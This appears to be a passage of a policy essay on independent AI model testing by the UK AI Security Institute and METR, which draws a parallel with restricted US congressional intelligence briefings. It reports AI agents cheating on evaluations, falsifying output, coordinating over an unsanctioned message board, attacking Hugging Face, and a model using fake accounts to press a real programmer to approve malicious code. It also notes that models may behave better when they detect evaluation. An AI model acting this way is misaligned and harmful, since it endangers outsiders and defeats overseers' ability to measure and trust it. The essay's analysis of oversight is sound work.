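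The December agreement has more to do with the institute's own work. AISI described it as "a new research MOU", and Google DeepMind announced that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute and publish joint reports. That access is for joint research and is not a promise to hand over every new model before release, which the company could have made after facing the Gemini complaint four months earlier. In May 2026 the institute added a collaboration with Microsoft on "high-risk capability evaluation, safeguard testing, and societal resilience research", announced on the same day as the American institute's own agreement with the company.

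The public descriptions contain very little about confidentiality. In early 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its methods secret, so that nobody could prepare a model to pass its tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or national security information. It is not publicly known who decides that a result is proprietary, how many days before release a developer must provide a model, whether the developer may ask for changes to a draft or delay publication, or whether the institute may show its findings to outside experts. Some practices are known, such as OpenAI's supply of helpful-only versions in 2025 and the few days the institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these can change from one model to the next.

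Joint research also brings testers and developers close together. The institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a 2025 study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The institute tells applicants that its technical staff of more than 100 includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and offers them "priority access to top models". If it lost this access, it would lose the models it tests and one of the ways it attracts staff.

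### How findings reach developers and the public

Much of what the institute finds goes to developers in private. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes evaluations as feeding into daily dealings with companies, national security partners and other governments. Private reporting is normal for security flaws, because people who find one in a program usually tell its maker before they tell the public. But the public then cannot check whether the developer fixed the flaw, or whether the institute thought the fix was good enough.

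In May 2024 the institute published its first results, on five models that it labelled by colour without naming their developers (AISI, 2024). The tests included "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The most capable models solved more than half of the challenges written for high-school students but did much worse on those at university level. Simple attacks got past the safeguards of all five models.

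All five models were already public, so the labels weren't needed to protect launch plans. The labels may have made it easier for developers to cooperate. But because of the labels, a business choosing between the models could learn that one was much better at hacking than another, but not which one.

The institute named the models in two evaluations it published with its American counterpart in November and December 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* noted that these were its only two detailed evaluations, and that it had tested 22 models without naming them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of work with more than 30 models but presented aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregated results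 show how fast the field is moving and protect each company from comparison with its rivals.

In 2026 the institute reported on named models far more often. It published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and called GPT-5.5 the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score earned by cheating does not measure skill, so the finding raises doubts about the institute's testing as well as the models.

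The institute's findings also appear in developers' own documents, such as those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which credit the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the total at dozens, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department. A credit is good evidence that the institute found a real flaw, because the company has no reason to invent one in its own product, but readers can learn little from it about what the company chose to leave out.

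### The incident in the institute's own tests

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation the month before. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute was running Anthropic's Mythos 5 without its safety filters. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to press a real programmer, who had no part in the test, to approve malicious code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on.

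On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. A longer investigation, on 23 October, examined why the model had behaved as it did. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models had behaved better, but they disagreed about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being evaluated. If they had detected it, the improvement might not carry over to real use, a doubt that also applied to the institute's sabotage tests.

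### September and October 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved organisations only. The company's announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), limited access to "a set of US organisations" for the time being and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The institute had tested Anthropic's earlier frontier models before release, and this was the first one the company did not submit.

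OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, on 3 September, and classed the model's cyber capability as "critical". The institute tested Astra that week, so at this point the gap affected one company.

By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1, and other outlets had taken up the story. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not mention the model. Under Greg Clark's proposal of 2024, the government, rather than a newspaper, would have announced that the model had not been submitted.

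Some coverage mentioned the decision alongside the institute's report on Mythos 5, published weeks earlier. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) put both in its headline, but noted that Anthropic had given no reason and had not linked the two. ITPro described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

On 22 September Andy Burnham, the prime minister, met Trump at the United Nations. In a speech there Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

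Two days later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, who had helped to halt the American institute's reports in June. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received them, and had made the request because "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The June executive order similarly lets developers show a model to the US government before other partners receive it.

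The official also described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the testing of Astra, unless American testers had finished testing the model before British testers began.

A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Politico understood that Anthropic had so far complied. Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that the company had not submitted. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

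On 28 September, while the request was still in force, the institute published a new evaluation of Astra. In simulations, the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters saw this as a softer stance on international safety work, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters.

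Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The gap in testing was probably longer, because Mythos 5.1 had launched 40 days before the reversal became public and nobody has published the date of the White House's request. The reversal came too late for pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had already released. It also came too late for Sol and Luna if OpenAI complied with the request.

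The request makes it less likely that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its report on Mythos 5. The White House approached OpenAI too, and Anthropic's announcement had mentioned coordination with the US government from the start. After the export controls in June, the company also had good reason not to treat a request from Washington as optional. Retaliation remains possible, but showing it would require evidence beyond the timing.

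The memoranda did not protect the institute against the White House, which was not a party to them, and better relations with Anthropic would not have helped.

### How far the institute defers

Because the institute depends on developers, there is good reason to expect it to defer to them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when public and company assessments differ. It listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law and policy.

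On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported that access had returned, AISI set out its views on how developers should manage risk in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and would instead contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort. This could be read as reassurance to the companies that had just become free to share their models again.

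It is probably less than that. The institute could not mandate anything, and the decision to legislate belongs to ministers and Parliament. It presented the document as a response to Burnham's speech of 22 September, which suggests that work on it began before the reversal. The institute also warned in it that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and suggested that best practice could later inform formal standards. Still, an adviser without powers may recommend that others use theirs, and the institute chose to emphasise cooperation while parliamentarians were considering compulsion. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute that month as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

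The vulnerabilities credited to the institute are weak evidence that it does not defer to developers. Developers benefit when someone finds flaws before criminals do, so a tester can please a company by finding many of them. A company would rather not hear that its model is unfit for release, or that its account of the model is wrong.

By that measure, the institute's work in September and October is more persuasive. It published an unflattering result about OpenAI's flagship model four days after it and the public learned that OpenAI might stop supplying new ones. In October it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about why newer models had behaved better, less than two weeks after the company became free to share models with it again. An institute that feared losing access could have delayed both publications, and few outsiders would have known. It has also published critical findings about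 both closed models, whose developers it depends on, and Chinese models that anyone can download.

The incident report is more ambiguous evidence of candour. In it, the institute admitted a failure in its own work and described alarming behaviour by a leading developer's model. But the agents had approached real people, who might have told the story themselves, so keeping quiet would have been risky. The later publications on the causes and the security changes are stronger evidence, because the institute could have stopped after the first report.

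In these cases, the institute has been frank about what models do but has said much less about what companies do. It reported that Astra attempted attacks and that Mythos 5 deceived a stranger. When Google supplied a model late and Anthropic did not supply one, the complaints came from parliamentarians and the press. This may be deference, or it may be the usual division of labour in British government, where officials establish facts and ministers criticise companies. If it is the division of labour, ministers did not do their part in September, when the government's public response to not receiving a model was that collaboration continued.

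The institute's closeness to its own government makes this harder to judge. Transformer reported that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These links give the institute a way to get its findings to the head of government, which the American institute seems to have lacked during the Mythos affair. They also give it reasons, unrelated to any developer, to avoid a public quarrel with Washington.

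Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce the institute's dependence on developers by giving it work besides testing models before release. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI evaluators and lead international research on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. Its free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's standard. An institute known for this work would lose less if a developer refused it access. It would still need unreleased models to find flaws before the public uses them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that only legislation would let it demand them.

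## METR's reviews and the developers' control over what it publishes

Neither government institute publishes the terms on which developers let it test their models. METR, a private non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes much more about its own terms. Its staff test models before release, study developers' internal data and review the reports that companies write about their own risks. They have no legal right to do this and work under confidentiality terms, but METR usually tells readers what a developer could remove from a report and whether the missing material affected its conclusions.

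### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It judged that GPT-5, and models a few steps beyond it, were very unlikely to automate AI research or to keep themselves running outside human control, unless progress suddenly sped up.

METR's staff saw the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), they used AI to search that reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. They thought this unlikely, but they caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

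METR's report on GPT-5 carried a "Note on independence", which METR repeated in its November evaluation of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, listed the redactions in an online comment. They covered the details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that none of them affected the conclusions.

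The wording of the checklist matters. In November METR published a summary of OpenAI's new assurances, including one that the company knew of no evidence that would "directly contradict" METR's core results. A company could truthfully write that while holding evidence that contradicted them indirectly. Readers could see this qualification in the November report, which also told them that METR had not verified the assurances and was assuming they were true. They could not check OpenAI's wording for similar gaps in the GPT-5 report.

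METR explained OpenAI's power over its text most fully in June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions or tone as a result of the review (METR, 2026). But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

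OpenAI nevertheless approved an unflattering report. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made it almost impossible to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

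OpenAI's right to block conclusions could still have affected the report, because testers who know a company can block a sentence may write a milder one to begin with. METR's statement that it changed nothing after the review does not rule this out, and only the early drafts could show whether it happened.

### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026 METR investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning.

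Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most commonly, they wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could trick the scorer. Agents falsified output in more than 7% of the records, though they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved.

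The report began with a redaction summary, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had already limited the investigation in other ways. The agreement restricted it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. METR could not assess the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report could not include criticism of them for OpenAI to cut. The scope also excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

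METR disclosed these exclusions, and so did Greenblatt in his summary. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the 91-page independent report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

Some commenters on the online forum LessWrong objected to calling *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* independent. One argued that OpenAI could redact what it disliked and refuse to invite METR back if the findings displeased it. Another complained that the investigators could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use that model either.

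The commenters also noticed a problem that METR itself had reported. Because they had so little time, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the records, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken a small part in the incident. In one case, a model reading the records failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. In a longer investigation, people could have read more of the records themselves.

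On the other hand, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when the data proved inadequate, though it had planned only two days of access. It also continued to work with METR after the report, which could not discuss OpenAI's safeguards. Within two months of the report, OpenAI had let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking one of those safeguards, its system for monitoring its internal agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities and published their results in October, according to METR's *Updates*.

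### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

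METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR told readers that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing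 what they covered.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This explanation is plausible, since rivals would like to know how a company had doubled its pace, and helping them could add to the risks METR was studying. But outsiders cannot check it, because they cannot tell whether a redaction was made to protect a research method or to avoid embarrassment.

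Readers cannot reach METR's conclusion from the unredacted evidence alone. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team that saw it might have reached a different number.

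Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR staff members who had investigated the OpenAI incident, had warned about this kind of reliance in a personal essay in September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that nobody can develop safety standards while depending on opaque judgement. Readers of the November report had to depend on METR's judgement, and many seem to have done so. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner.

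On 15 October, while METR was still at work, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) put the team at six people and reported that Anthropic had no veto over publication of the risk analysis. The November report shows that such a promise may cover little, because a company can give up its veto over a conclusion and still remove most of the reasons given for it.

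### What METR could say against Anthropic

On the same day as its assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

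The August report had therefore understated the acceleration, and METR thought this could matter for Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been harsher in May. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about the same risk, and criticised the company for relying on an internal survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Despite this, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks from August. In September METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, although Anthropic did not submit that model to the British institute.

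This is good evidence that confidential access does not have to silence a reviewer, but the November disagreement did little harm to Anthropic. METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. METR's finding supported that argument, even though METR criticized the company's report. A stricter test would be a finding that Anthropic should stop using a model, based on evidence that the company wanted to keep secret.

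METR also needed Anthropic's consent to explain the disagreement as clearly as it did. The private estimates were non-public information, so the company could have redacted them. METR could then have said that it disagreed and that its reasons depended on missing material, but it could not have shown that Anthropic expressed less confidence in private than in public. These terms let the company limit how much of METR's argument readers can check, even though METR decides its own verdict.

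### Payment, free computing and friendships

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. An earlier post by METR's Elizabeth Barnes described a looser rule, under which METR was open to donations from most employees of AI companies, though not senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half its funding.

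Other evaluators do take developers' money. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had paid some private consultants, but that payment did not depend on their findings. Experiments with auditors suggest that who pays them can change what they report, so METR's rule probably removes a source of bias.

But METR does accept free use of developers' models. It estimated, in a figure quoted in the LessWrong discussion, that OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth for the August investigation. Access to unreleased models and companies' internal records is even harder to replace, because donors cannot buy it for METR.

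In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges also argued that METR was too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

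The reviews published since then weaken the first objection, because METR criticised Anthropic publicly despite its social ties. They don't answer the objection about authority, because METR can tell readers that a risk report is misleading but cannot make the company correct it.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for METR's staff to catch one another's mistakes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename. These rules protect developers against leaks, but a colleague with no stake in METR's relationship with them may never see the evidence.

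### Whether a government tester could do the same

A government institute could begin each report by stating whether the developer had a right to remove text, whether it had used that right, and whether any conclusion depended on what was removed. Ordinary commercial secrecy should seldom prevent this. If a company removed two figures without changing the result, an official could usually say so without revealing the figures. The US government's index of the records it withheld from Protect Democracy works in a similar way.

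Classification is a harder obstacle, because even the existence of a finding may be secret. The June executive order classified the American cyber benchmarks, so an official might need permission even to mention that a result was missing. The US institute would also have to be free again to publish its reports on American models.

A government tester would need to disclose who asked for each cut, which METR does not do. Only the developer can redact METR's reports on these terms, but a government institute also answers to ministers or the White House. Without this disclosure, readers might blame a company for a passage that officials removed for their own reasons.

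The statement would also have to cover what the tester was never allowed to examine. Otherwise, a developer could limit what the tester investigates instead of redacting its findings, as OpenAI did in August. A tester can judge a redaction properly only if it has read the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions of a draft. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that, for the February 2026 report, METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind its claims.

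Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which opens with such a statement. Three of those companies also have memoranda with the British government, so its institute could reasonably ask them for the same terms. Developers might still refuse to accept such a statement from a government, because the public and the courts give more weight to a government's words than to METR's.

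## Briefings that barred legislators from consulting anyone, 2001 to 2010, and the parallel in AI testing

METR keeps an unreleased model secret from most of its staff, but some American legislators have worked under tighter limits. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials told a handful of legislators about a warrantless wiretapping programme and forbade them to discuss it with staff, lawyers or other members of their committees. A legislator with doubts could raise them only with people who already knew about the programme, most of whom were running it or had approved it.

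### The law on telling eight leaders

Congress wrote the restricted briefing into law in 1980. President Jimmy Carter had sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the intelligence committees learned of it only afterwards. Most members reportedly accepted the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman, thought the secrecy reflected distrust. He suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

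*Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013), a study for Congress's research service, describes the resulting procedure for covert action, which means trying to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president first approves a "finding", a formal decision that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Normally he must report the finding to both intelligence committees before the operation begins.

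If the president decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential, he may instead tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee and the two party leaders in each chamber. He must give reasons for the restriction and supply the two chairs with signed copies of the finding. He must also tell the eight before the operation starts and inform them of any significant change to it.

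The eight legislators can object to an operation but cannot veto it. Over time, they could persuade the committees not to refill the reserve fund that pays for covert action, though they would have to tell the committees about the operation to do so.

The statute does not mention notes, staff or advisers, and the limits on them came from custom. Representative Jane Harman, a California Democrat who attended such briefings, complained to President George W. Bush in 2006 that members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. In 1980, however, the law's sponsors had intended the eight to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures that the committees would write. Erwin found no sign of such procedures in the committees' rules, and members said that any that existed had come from the executive branch.

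For sensitive programmes other than covert action, officials often used a smaller, wholly informal version, telling only the four committee leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* found that arguably no statute restricts whether those leaders share what they hear with their committees, and that apparently none covers access for cleared staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded that the bar seemed more a convention than a binding requirement. Bayh had treated it as a convention, and he and the committee's senior Republican, Barry Goldwater, shared some of what a president told them with the full committee and kept some to themselves.

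Legislators who kept silent after 2001 were therefore obeying a rule that Congress had not made. Their silence looks like deference, but anyone who broke the rule risked being told less at the next briefing and being blamed for any later leak.

### Wiretapping without warrants

Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications between the United States and other countries, without the court orders usually required, when it believed that a party had links to al-Qaeda. On 25 October 2001 White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, told the four committee leaders about the programme. In their *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, the inspectors general of the agencies involved counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff by January 2007. Only 17 took place before the press revealed the programme in December 2005.

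Tom Daschle, then leader of the Senate Democrats, attended briefings in 2002 and 2004. *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings* (Kalven, 2006), a post for the liberal watchdog Media Matters, quotes his account to Newsweek. Officials forbade him to take notes, bring staff or speak to anyone about what he heard. He later said that the briefings had left out important information, and that "you don't even know what questions to ask". Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee when the programme began, said that nobody had told him it would involve eavesdropping on American citizens.

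The narrow format may also have been unlawful for this programme. *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming, January 2006) pointed out that in 1991 Congress had restricted notice to only eight leaders to cases of covert action. Wiretapping looked more like ordinary intelligence collection, because it gathers information and does not try to influence events abroad. The law required the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees fully and currently informed of such collection, so telling only eight leaders "would appear to be inconsistent with the law".

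Cumming also set out the government's likely reply. The same law required agencies to show "due regard" for protecting sources and methods, and Congress had accepted that in extremely rare circumstances they might withhold sensitive aspects of a programme, though it had not explicitly accepted that they could hide a programme's existence from the committees. The government's stronger argument was that committee leaders had accepted narrow briefings for years. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that Representative Pete Hoekstra, the Republican chair of the House committee, rejected Cumming's reading and complained of bias to the head of the research service. Cumming's memorandum relied on press descriptions of a secret programme, and it is a legal argument about the statute rather than a ruling.

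Both committees' rules gave every member access to all the papers the committee received. But an oral briefing at which nobody may take notes produces no papers, so the rules were little use to members who had not attended.

The best evidence of the harm such secrecy does comes from inside the executive branch, where the White House also limited who could know about the programme. The attorney general learned of it on the day he signed the first authorisation to certify its legality. The Justice Department's inspector general found that too few of the department's lawyers had access to the programme early on to review its legality adequately. Department officials, who worked for the president and had no partisan reason to find fault, later identified what they saw as serious factual and legal flaws in the early analysis by John Yoo, one of the department's lawyers. The dispute that followed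 nearly led several senior officials to resign in March 2004.

### Rockefeller's sealed letter

Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chair of the Senate committee in January 2003. On 17 July he attended a briefing with Vice President Dick Cheney, the heads of the CIA and NSA, and the other three committee leaders, and he wrote to Cheney the same day. According to the National Security Archive's *Wiretap Debate Déjà Vu* (2006), he wrote by hand because none of his aides were cleared to know about the programme.

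Rockefeller told Cheney that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" them. He needed more information and access to "independent legal or technical expertise" to settle his concerns. The meeting had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of data for signs of terrorism, according to passages of the letter in emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing*.

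Rockefeller needed both legal and technical advice. A lawyer could have told him whether a president may order such surveillance without a court's approval, but the answer might depend on whose calls the equipment collected, which was a question for an engineer. The NSA had plenty of lawyers and engineers, and he could have questioned those who briefed him, but they were not the "independent" advisers he meant.

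He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices "to ensure that I have a record of this communication" (NBC News, *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*). He could not show it to anyone while the programme was secret, but the copy would let him prove later that he had written it. He released it on 19 December 2005, two days after Bush defended the programme by citing more than a dozen congressional briefings.

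The committee's Republican chair, Pat Roberts, said he had no memory of Rockefeller objecting at their many briefings and recalled him voicing support, most recently two weeks earlier. He told The Washington Times (2005) that a senator had real power over the executive, and that this did not include "feigning helplessness". Cheney later called the letter self-protective and said everybody in the room had "signed up" to the programme, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*. Hayden told the inspectors general that no legislator had ever suggested stopping the programme.

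Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have spoken to him and the other members who knew, but they worked under the same restrictions and could not have supplied the expertise Rockefeller wanted. Hayden's statement is also consistent with the letter, because Rockefeller had told Cheney that he could not judge, but had not asked him to stop. Nobody outside the briefings knew this, so the government could present Rockefeller's silence as consent. Developers can use confidential tests in a similar way. When British parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google cited checks by outside testers, including the UK institute, as reassurance.

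Accounts differ even on whether the briefing on the programme that July day was Rockefeller's first. His staff told UPI (2005) that it was, while emptywheel counts it as his second.

### Harman's letter and the argument about 2002

On 5 February 2003, the CIA's general counsel, Scott Muller, briefed Harman and Porter Goss, the House committee's chair, on the agency's interrogation of terrorism suspects. Harman had been the committee's senior Democrat for only a few weeks. Muller assured them that lawyers at the CIA, the Justice Department and the National Security Council had found the methods lawful.

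Five days later Harman wrote to him to ask what policy review, as opposed to legal review, had taken place and whether the president had approved the methods. She also urged the agency not to destroy a videotape of Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda suspect, because it would be "the best proof that the written record is accurate" if anyone later questioned it. Her letter and his reply appear in the Office of Congresswoman Jane Harman's *Lawmaker Had Urged CIA in February 2003 Letter to Preserve Tape* (2008).

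Muller replied on 28 February that he did not think it appropriate to comment on policy, but that it was "fair to assume" the executive branch had addressed policy as well as legal matters. He did not mention the tape or answer Harman's question about the president. The CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes in 2005, according to the ABA Journal's *Congresswoman Releases Letter Opposing Videotape Destruction*. Harman kept asking for the Justice Department's legal opinions at later briefings but never received them. She felt unable to discuss the matter publicly until Hayden, by then the CIA's director, acknowledged the destruction in December 2007.

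Harman could see what to ask without a specialist, and a lawyer at her side could not have made Muller answer. She needed a right to the documents, which she did not have. Roll Call's *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing* (2009) relayed a Washington Post report that Michael Sheehy, an aide to Democrat Nancy Pelosi, attended an early 2003 briefing with Harman at which officials discussed waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. If so, the bar on staff was not uniform.

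Pelosi's own briefing, on 4 September 2002, caused a longer argument. According to a chart of congressional briefings that the CIA released in 2009, officers described to her "the enhanced techniques that had been employed" on Abu Zubaydah, whom the agency had waterboarded at least 83 times in August 2002. Pelosi insisted she had been told only that the government was considering certain methods for future use and that lawyers had judged them legal (Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques*, 2009).

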